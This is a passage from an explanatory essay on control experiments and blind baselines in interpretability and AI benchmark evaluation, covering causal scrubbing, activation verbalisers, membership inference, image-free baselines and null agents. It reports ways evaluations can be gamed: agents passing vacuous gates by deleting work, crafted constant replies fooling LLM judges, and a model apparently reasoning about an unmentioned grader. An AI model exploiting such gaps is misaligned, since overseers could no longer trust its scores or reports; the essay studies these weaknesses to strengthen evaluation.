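- Converting back with φ⁻¹ gives (1, 1).

The verb coordinate has moved from −1 to 1, so the model now predicts "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing in the network. The map itself made the connection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature* and prove that a linear map can create one whenever three conditions hold. One direction has to separate the inputs, another has to steer the output, and the separation has to be clean enough relative to the spread within each group. Rotations can do the same under stricter conditions. (In this example, a rotation of 45 degrees would move the verb coordinate only from −1 to 0.)

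They found such features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this transformation made the subject's gender control the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, it seemed to find the carry in two-digit addition. A benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable, but rotations had failed to locate it. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the supposed carry from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind usually produced the expected answer.

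To check whether the model used this carry, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations around the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the outputs. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement in number, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the right output. The carry direction could also be made to add or subtract numbers other than 10, which a real carry wouldn't do.

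They also removed the plane altogether. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This is weaker evidence than the geometry because a model can lose one copy of a variable and use another, as Jiang's experiments show. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that models can compensate for missing parts.

Whether every such feature is spurious depends partly on definition. Makelov and colleagues had earlier found interventions that succeeded by using directions the model normally ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation can overlap with such directions, so using them isn't a fault in itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead require that the two directions be causally unrelated, but admit that this is hard to define inside a network. Gender and verb number clearly meet this requirement. For the carry,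 the argument depends on the geometry, and the model may still hold a real carry variable in some other form.

An absurd rule is a useful negative control. If a class of maps can align a model with a rule the model plainly doesn't follow, then aligning the model with a sensible rule is weak evidence that it follows that rule.

### Hypotheses that causal scrubbing cannot reject

*Causal scrubbing*, a method associated with the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes, without training a map. The hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a part only computes whether a number is greater than 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the method as intervening on every connection in the network. Connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations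 from random inputs, and the others receive activations from inputs with the same value for the relevant variable. The hypothesis passes if the network's average loss stays the same.

Causal scrubbing can reject wrong hypotheses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applies it to a program that adds four digits in a known order, and tests 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis gave an error of 0, hypotheses that got more of the order wrong gave larger errors, and random labels gave an error of 68.2. But the post also describes two kinds of wrong hypothesis that pass.

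Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a hypothesis that describes the right input and output but the wrong steps in between. Suppose a program compares two positive numbers x₀ and x₁ by comparing their reciprocals, and the hypothesis leaves out the reciprocals. Scrubbing replaces the activation 1/x₀ with one from another input that has the same x₀, and therefore the same 1/x₀, so the replacement changes nothing and the error is exactly 0. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) shows that a restriction to linear maps would help here, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve (x, 1/x). Breaking the hypothesis into smaller steps can also help. Scrubbing can't identify the sorting algorithm if the hypothesis treats sorting as a single step, but it can reject a detailed account of the wrong algorithm.

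Others get even the input and output wrong, and pass because their errors cancel. In one of the post's examples, the task is to add a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or +1. The program adds them correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. A false hypothesis says that the last entry doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last entry | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
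|---|---|---|---|
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| unchanged | 50% | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Random labels gave an error of 6. This can also happen when the program is no better than guessing. In another example, the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and the program returns the first bit, which is right half the time. The hypothesis that only the second bit matters also passes, because randomising the first bit still leaves the program right half the time.

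Comparing the errors case by case exposes the problem. In the table, the average error doesn't change, but the average absolute change is 1. Researchers could also look for the worst replacement that the hypothesis allows, which here gives an error of 4. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at individual examples, especially for models with a high loss on the task, because they have more room for improvements to offset the damage.

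Commenters on the post disagree about whether to do this every time. One argues that researchers sometimes want to explain only why a model does well on average, and that a good explanation needn't account for random interference inside the network. Another replies that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may matter a lot on another. Both positions are reasonable. An unchanged average can support a claim about average performance, but it is poor evidence that the last entry doesn't matter.

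## Tests that can be passed without the thing being tested

A test can also be vacuous because its questions give away the answers. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can read X-rays, so they write multiple-choice questions with four options each. If the wording alone reveals the answer to a fraction s of the questions, a model that ignores the X-rays will get those right and can guess the rest. Its expected score is

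s + (1 − s)/4.

When s is 0.6, this comes to 70%. If researchers take any score above 65% as a sign that a model can read X-rays, models will usually pass whether or not they can read them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The remedy is to give the same test to a blind baseline, which never sees the X-ray, and compare the model with that baseline instead of with random guessing. If the baseline scores as well as the model, the score doesn't show whether the model used the X-ray or took the shortcut.

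### Describing activations in words

Several interpretability methods translate activations into natural language. One model, the *target*, processes a text. Researchers then insert some of its activations into a second model, the *verbaliser*, which answers questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into an ordinary language model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbaliser for this task and inserts a whole layer's activations, one for every token.

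Earlier papers had evaluated LIT and Patchscopes on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. As a blind baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the text, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. A verbaliser can therefore do well on this benchmark by working out what the text was and answering from its own knowledge, which researchers call *text inversion*. Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from a layer's activations. An ordinary Llama answering from the reconstructions scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for LIT.

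A target's activations depend on only two things, the text x and the model's weights θ. An auditor can already read x, so a test of whether a tool reveals anything about the model itself should depend on θ. Li and colleagues built one by fine-tuning the target on biographies of invented people, which the verbaliser had never seen. The table gives the accuracy for each person's country of origin:

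| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| The same countries, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and countries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's high accuracy in the top row could come from the verbaliser guessing a likely country from a name. Shuffling the countries removed that shortcut, and LIT's accuracy fell to 0.03. The verbalisers' answers matched the original countries better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

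The zeros in the bottom row are harder to interpret because the target had learned the biographies but might not represent a person's country in the activations that the verbaliser received. On a version with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe scored only 0.18 to 0.38, so the probe is a weak positive control. Li and colleagues also ran a useful negative control, in which the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful tool would have had nothing to report, but Patchscopes scored 0.24 to 0.50 and LIT 0.12 to 0.45.

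Some newer tools have passed a harder test. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) pairs a model that describes an activation in words with one that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When three such models received the same text, the NLA gave a different answer for each. Text inversion can't explain this, because only the weights differed. By contrast, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that NLA descriptions are almost always enough to identify which conversation an activation came from. A summary of the conversation would also be enough, so this result doesn't show that the descriptions contain anything that isn't in the transcript.

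How capable the blind reader should be depends on the claim. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had models infer three properties that a text reveals only indirectly: a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This supports the claim that the descriptions bring out something Qwen3-8B represents but doesn't report when asked, though the NLA might instead be better at drawing inferences from text it has reconstructed. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to Opus would have learned little about these properties from the descriptions.

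A comparison can also be unfair to the tool. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations, why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the activation of only the last token, and 2.10 when given the activations of the last 50. The higher score was better than Qwen3-8B's score with the full text.

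### CHIVE and the transcript-only baseline

Auditors already use these tools on models before release. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor the model's output. It therefore matters whether an auditor can learn more from such tools than from the transcript.

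In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that searches a model's replies for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code and said that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

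Such experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor model reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept only clear cases, where the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

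| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues found that none of the tools helped compared with the transcript-only baseline, and two made Gemini worse. If they had compared the tools with guessing instead, 0.81 would have looked like a success. The baseline comparison gave similar results for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls.

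The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. One reason may be that the descriptions mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but stated the causal connection between them for only 3 of 479 true claims.

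This result lacks a positive control. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well a predictor could do without running the edit. If the activations contain nothing useful beyond the transcript for these questions, even a perfect tool would show no gain. Similar tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, so they can work in other settings. One positive control would be to add questions about such models to CHIVE and check that the tools help there. Another would be to give the predictor a correct explanation in the format of a tool's output, to test whether it can use good evidence.

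Karvonen and colleagues also used a blind baseline to test the claim that NLAs are good at suggesting hypotheses. The original NLA paper presented four cases in which the tool revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for guesses. In every case, each model had the cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues write that most case studies in the company's system cards don't compare the tools with reading the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive only. That seems right, although a tool that confirms what the transcript suggests can still be useful.

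### Models that explain their own activations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to explain its own activations does better than a different model fine-tuned to explain them, even a more capable one. The paper calls this advantage *privileged access*.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection in the strong sense but not sufficient, because a model can use its internal states without representing anything about them. A copy of the target may have an advantage over another model even if it can't introspect in this sense, because its later layers can already use the activations of its earlier ones, whereas the other model has to learn how to translate them first. Li and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. LIT scored 0.79 on currencies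 when Llama read Llama's activations and 0.00 when Ministral was given them instead, although Ministral knew the currencies well enough to score 0.85 on the same questions from the text.

Compatible activations can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 paper also finds an advantage when models predict the effect of removing part of a text. A copy still has an advantage in that task, since it can carry out much the same computation as the target. But this advantage may be fragile. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about how one of them responds to edited prompts, and the model predicting its own behaviour did no better than the other. They aren't sure why their results differ from the 2025 paper's.

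Singh and colleagues also found blind baselines that match apparent introspection. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted questions into three groups by how strongly a model's activations favoured what it knew over a false statement in the prompt, then asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the group using only the raw embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On Llama-3-70B's groups, the classifier scored 0.50 and 0.55, and the model had scored 0.46 and 0.54. On Gemma-3-27B's groups, the classifier scored 0.57 and 0.50, and the model had scored 0.48 and 0.42.

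Blind baselines like this one don't work when researchers add a vector to a model's activations and test whether the model detects it, because the text alone doesn't reveal the change. Singh and colleagues instead used a matched control, a prompt that pushes the model towards the same concept without editing its activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these cases too, so they may have been detecting something unusual rather than a change to their activations.

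### Guessing what was in the training data

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers use these attacks to look for privacy leaks, copyrighted material and contaminated benchmarks. To evaluate an attack, they need texts the model was trained on (members) and texts it wasn't (non-members). The attack has to use the model's behaviour, such as how well it predicts each text, to tell the two groups apart.

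Large models often have no suitable held-out texts, so researchers have collected non-members (texts the model was not trained on) afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared attacks on this dataset at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members. The best published attack caught 43.2% of the members. Two methods that did not use the language model caught more: a rule that only looked at the dates in the text caught 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words caught 94.7%.

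In a later replication, *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) got an AUROC of 0.970 on WikiMIA from word counts, which don't depend on the model. Testing how much of a text's real continuation the model could reproduce gave only 0.52. A good score on WikiMIA is therefore almost no evidence that an attack has extracted anything from a model.

Das and colleagues found blind methods that beat the best reported attacks on all eight datasets they studied, including some whose creators had tried to prevent this. One dataset compares arXiv papers from February and March 2023. GPT-4 came out in March, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely to contain either its name or a phrase linked to a conference deadline. The blind method did only slightly better than the best attack there, catching 2.7% of members against 2.5%, with 1% false alarms. The creators of LAION-MI, a set of image captions,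 had filtered the two groups until they were hard to tell apart on average. The groups still differed in their unusual captions, and a blind method caught 8.9% of members, while the best attack caught 2.5%.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using the order of training. The Pythia developers shuffled their training data and saved copies of the models during training. For any saved copy, the data already used are members and the data still to come are non-members, and the shuffle makes the two groups alike. On this split, four blind methods had AUROCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Without the shortcut, six published attacks lost their apparent success. Their AUROCs were 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

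But this doesn't show that the models leak nothing. Wang and colleagues cite stronger attacks that have succeeded on language models by training many others for comparison, which they couldn't afford to do. A model can also memorise a few texts without much changing the average. Maricato took 500 training documents that contained an email address or telephone number and gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number within 32 attempts and did not produce it after an unrelated text. The unrelated text is a good control for addresses that the model produces everywhere, but not for those that anyone could guess from a name and an employer in the preceding text. A model that had never seen the document would be a better control for those.

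Probes for contamination have the same weakness as the published attacks. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites as a cautionary example an earlier activation probe that had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, where the two sets of items came from the same source. Braun tried to correct for surface differences between the two sets of texts, but the correction was itself noisy, and accounting for that noise raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A blind score is also an estimate, so confirming a small lead over it takes more data than confirming the same lead over a fixed 50%.

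### Visual questions without the image

Many benchmarks for models that process images contain questions that a model can answer without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on multiple-choice questions about volume, where guessing would give 20%. Scores on three other tasks barely changed without images, and many of the scores that stayed similar came from giving the same common answer every time. But scores on two tasks fell by up to 60 points, so the fault lies in particular tasks rather than in visual testing as a whole.

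Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. The models often described images that didn't exist, and kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by flipping a coin. Subtracting the score expected from guessing before taking the ratio gives a fairer comparison. MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%:

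| Model | Without images | With images | Accuracy kept | Kept after subtracting guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues write that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. These figures, which come from their counts for a later experiment, contradict that for Gemini-3-Pro, which gained 39.9 points from images, more than it scored without them. The benchmark is still a poor measure of vision, because models keep a third to two-thirds of their advantage over guessing when the images are removed.

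A small text-only model trained on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark beat every leading multimodal model it was compared with on held-out questions. It also outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, even though it hadn't learned to read X-rays.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. If three models guess independently on a five-option benchmark with no shortcuts, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the method would delete about half of a good benchmark. The remaining questions are also biased against the models that took part. Each model got all of them wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score 0. GPT-5.1's score on one benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from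 guessing, but that doesn't mean that seeing the images made its answers worse. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

### When a blind baseline fails

A blind baseline that scores well exposes a shortcut, but one that scores badly is weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, because it may have missed it. On MIMIR, a membership dataset made from the official training and test splits of Pythia's training corpus, Maricato's date rule had an AUROC of 0.556, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.646 on the same texts. The date rule's score alone would have suggested that the dataset was nearly clean.

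The usual image-free baseline is especially easy to weaken by accident. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they said nothing. A model that detects the missing image and declines to answer would score zero, even if the answer could be guessed from the question. As models get better at detecting missing images, unchanged benchmarks could therefore seem less answerable from text alone. For the same reason, a large drop in accuracy without images suggests that the questions require them but doesn't prove it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports drops of 34 to 61 points on the basic version of its questions and presents them as evidence that few can be answered from text alone.

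Training the blind model makes it a stronger baseline. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training it on the text of most of the test questions and scoring it on the rest, in rotation. This raised the blind score of Qwen2-7B by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, two benchmarks whose questions follow templates. Training helped little on MMMU, even though GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image. The shortcut on MMMU is mostly general knowledge, which a small model can't learn from the test questions. A thorough check therefore needs both a trained blind model and one with broad general knowledge.

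Researchers can find out what a blind baseline is able to detect by giving it a positive control. They plant a shortcut of known size and check whether the baseline finds it. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which every member begins with the same phrase. Suppose researchers add such a phrase to only a fraction p of the members. A perfect detector would rank those members above all the non-members and tie on everything else, so its AUROC would be

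p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

If a shortcut affects 5% of members, a perfect detector of it would have an AUROC of 0.525, which is less than two standard errors from 0.5 in CheckMIABench. The benchmark's AUROCs could therefore easily miss such a shortcut. Its other measure, the share of members caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, is better suited to finding one. By that measure, the perfect detector would catch about 6% of members, whereas the blind methods caught only 0.6 to 1.5%. This is good evidence against a shortcut of this size, provided the blind classifiers could have learned it, which only a test with a planted shortcut would confirm.

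Even a strong baseline can miss a shortcut if it is given only part of the input. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when a photograph is dark and the question contains the word "not", or when the photograph is bright and the question doesn't contain it, and "no" otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the photograph nor the question predicts the answer alone, but a rule that checks both the brightness and the word "not" gets every answer right without any understanding of the scene.

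*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) checks for shortcuts in tests of whether models recognise unanswerable questions about images. On part of an existing benchmark, a probe given only the questions had an AUROC of 100%, because the benchmark's designers had made questions unanswerable in ways that left traces in the text. On part of another, a probe given only the images also reached 100%, because of visible masking. These results are positive controls for the probes. On the paper's own benchmark, the question-only probe scored 48% and the image-only probe 47%, so neither the questions nor the images alone are likely to contain a shortcut as obvious as the ones in the other benchmarks. To look for shortcuts that require both the question and the image, researchers could train a simple classifier on crude features of each, such as the words in the question and the brightness of the image.

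## Benchmarks that give credit for doing nothing

A blind baseline has to answer the question without the image, but some benchmarks for agents give credit for doing nothing at all. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser. Agent benchmarks usually ignore the steps and check whether some condition holds once the agent has stopped. If the condition already held at the start, an agent that stops immediately passes. Running a null agent, which does nothing, is an easy way to find such tasks.

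### Refusals on τ-bench

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. At the end, the scorer compares the company's database with a target state. For some tasks it also checks whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this a "rigorous, deterministic evaluation criterion" that captures whether the agent understood the task. The description is fair for tasks that require a change to the database. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed a successful run after corrupting one of its database writes, and the score fell from 1.0 to 0.0.

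Checking only the final state of the database is not a fair test when the agent should refuse a request. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the rules forbid a refund and refuses, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returns immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes if the task has no required text. A pass is therefore evidence that the agent didn't wrongly issue a refund, but not that it looked at the ticket.

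*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for people who build or use agent benchmarks, and measures how often agents get credit for doing nothing. A null agent passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed only 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which replied with the entire database, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because a few tasks only check for text that appears word for word in the database.

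Zhang and colleagues later found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, compared with about 7 tasks at the earlier rate of 6.0%. Edits to the tasks between the two studies, or different ways of counting, could explain the difference. Neither figure applies to the successor, τ²-bench, which has 114 retail tasks and adds a telecom company, according to *Divergent Paths* (2026). But researchers still use the original benchmark. *CAST* (2026), for example, evaluates agents on the benchmark's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks.

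*CAST* reports a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The null agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for every k. It therefore compares better with less consistent agents as k increases. For example, an agent that passes each task with probability 0.6 scores 60% when k is 1, but only 0.6⁴, or 13%, when k is 4.

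### Correcting for the free tasks

The null agent's 38% corresponds to 19 of the 50 airline tasks. Suppose another agent averages 45%. If it passes all 19 free tasks, they account for 38 of its 45 percentage points, and it earned the other 7 on the remaining 62% of the benchmark. Its success rate on those 31 tasks is

(0.45 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.113, or about 11%.

This correction assumes that the agent passes every free task. Write b for the share of free tasks, q for the agent's pass rate on them and r for its pass rate on the rest. Its score is S = bq + (1 − b)r, so

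r = (S − bq) / (1 − b).

| Pass rate on the 19 free tasks | Implied pass rate on the other 31 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 45% | 45% |

The usual correction is therefore the lowest value of r that is consistent with the score. Real agents do fail free tasks, typically by giving in to the customer and making a change they should have refused. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of them, if it faced the same tasks, because its 35% is less than the 38% it would have got from the free tasks alone. (The correction would give it an impossible −5%.)

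The correction also gives no credit for refusing, even when an agent checks the rules and refuses for the right reason. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately avoids both problems and requires no more runs.

Some newer benchmarks build a correction into the score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asks agents to label large datasets and replaces every missing prediction with an uninformative one, such as an empty string or a confidence of 0.5. It then reports how much of the gap between this trivial baseline and a perfect score the agent closes, so an agent that submits nothing scores zero.

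*Agentick* (2026) uses the same kind of formula, with a random agent as the baseline and a hand-written solver, or *oracle*, as the upper limit. It computes the score separately for each task and difficulty level, which exposes free tasks that an overall correction can hide. If the baseline and the oracle both get full marks on a task, the formula divides by zero, and the designers have to deal with that task before they can report a score.

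On *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, a null agent scored 0.00 on all forty tasks and an oracle scored 1.0. These results show that none of the tasks starts out solved and that all of them have a solution. The paper's conclusion that no task is "solvable by accident" goes too far, because an agent that makes random changes, or one that copies out everything it can find, might still pass some of them.

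### Checks that an empty file passes

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the problem formally. The paper is about the software that runs an agent and decides when its work is finished. In its design, the work has to pass a *gate*, a check that the agent can't alter. A gate tests some condition P, and it is vacuous if P(∅) is true, where ∅ means the work is missing or empty. An agent can pass a vacuous gate on its first attempt by deleting the work.

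One of their own gates checked whether an agent had repaired a set of accounts. It required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, since 0 equals 0 and a statement about "every transaction" is true when there are no transactions. The agent was instructed not to delete rows, but the gate didn't check whether it had.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous gates in their own catalogue of 69 agent workflows, in code they had already reviewed and released. One of these gates passed work that wasn't empty. It searched legal documents for invented citations, using a pattern built from a list of known law reports. When a document cited an invented case from a report that wasn't on the list, the gate found no citations to check and passed the document. Invented citations are more likely than real ones to name an unlisted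 report, so the gate was more likely to miss them.

τ-bench and the ledger gate need different null agents. Doing nothing passes a refusal on τ-bench but fails the ledger gate, because the accounts start out with errors in them. Deleting everything passes the ledger gate but would fail on τ-bench, because an empty database doesn't match the target. Researchers should therefore try both an agent that leaves everything as it was and one that hands back nothing.

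The remedies differ too. Bhardwaj and colleagues added a check that the work exists. Their ledger gate now requires all the original transactions to be present, so an agent that deletes only some of them also fails. A gate that requires more than the task needs will reject good work. This kind of check wouldn't help with refusals on τ-bench, because the whole database is still present after a refusal.

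A null agent can also appear by accident. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' workflows, the agent's program couldn't load its configuration, so it exited without doing anything. The log still recorded a full set of failed attempts. On a τ-bench task where the correct response is to refuse, the same fault would have counted as a success.

### An empty database migration

Software engineers at EPAM Systems ran into the problem while testing how well language models can move database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes two of their measures that failed.

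The first measure compared what each piece of code printed on the two systems, and it gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0. Similarity scores often divide the amount of matching text by the total, and programmers commonly define the result as 1 when both are zero. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, so an empty migration, which never prints anything, got full marks on all 11. Even if it scored zero on the other nine, its average would be 0.55.

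The second measure was whether PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking whether the objects it refers to exist, so about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing. An empty migration outscored the real agent on every headline measure the team had published by then. On those 20 pieces of code, the real agent did not exactly match Oracle's behaviour in any non-trivial case until the team's fifth change to the agent's prompt.

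Grynets and colleagues now allow a headline measure f only if

f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), for some ε > 0.

They also refuse to tune prompts automatically against any measure that fails this test. Tuning against PostgreSQL's acceptance rate would have taught the agent to hide its code inside function bodies.

The rule is worth adopting, but it is lenient and its result depends on the reference agent. With the GPT-4o agent as the reference, τ-bench's airline tasks fail the rule, because the null agent scores 38% and the GPT-4o agent scores 35%. With a reference agent that scores 60%, the same tasks pass for any ε up to 0.22, although the null agent still passes 19 of them. Readers learn more from the null agent's score, which Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to publish in their checklist. By their assessment, the papers that introduced two popular benchmarks, OSWorld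 and KernelBench, don't report one.

A benchmark can pass the rule easily and still be nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues audited ComtradeBench, their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, cleans them and submits them with a summary and a log. They gave its scorer three submissions by hand:

| Submission | Benchmark score | Accuracy against the true records (F1) |
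|---|---|---|
| No records, with a tidy summary and log | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| The 2,345 correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

The empty submission scored well below the correct one, so the benchmark would have passed a null-agent check. But the invented records show that the scorer never compares records with the truth. It measures "correctness" by comparing the number of rows with the number the agent reports in its own summary.

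The benchmark's software also handled most of the task, such as retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates. Two leading models each scored 0.975, and a script with no language model scored 0.968. Zhang and colleagues then made the models do this work themselves and scored the records against the truth. Eight models then scored from 0 to 0.974. Neither change was enough on its own. Empty submissions also occurred in practice, with GPT-4o submitting no records in 16 of 30 runs of one task.

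### Constant answers and language-model judges

Researchers often use a language model to judge answers to tasks that have no single right answer, and these judges can also give credit for doing nothing. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the right answer to some tasks is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark's judge marks an empty reply to those tasks as correct.

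Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested judges with models that ignore the question and always give the same reply. (They call these "null models", in a different sense from the untrained networks that interpretability researchers use.) On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Constant replies that merely praised themselves or asked for a high rating won less than 1% of the time. But Zheng and colleagues also crafted a separate constant reply for each of three benchmarks, designed to mislead its judge, and these replies beat the best verified models of the time:

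| Benchmark | Crafted constant reply | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

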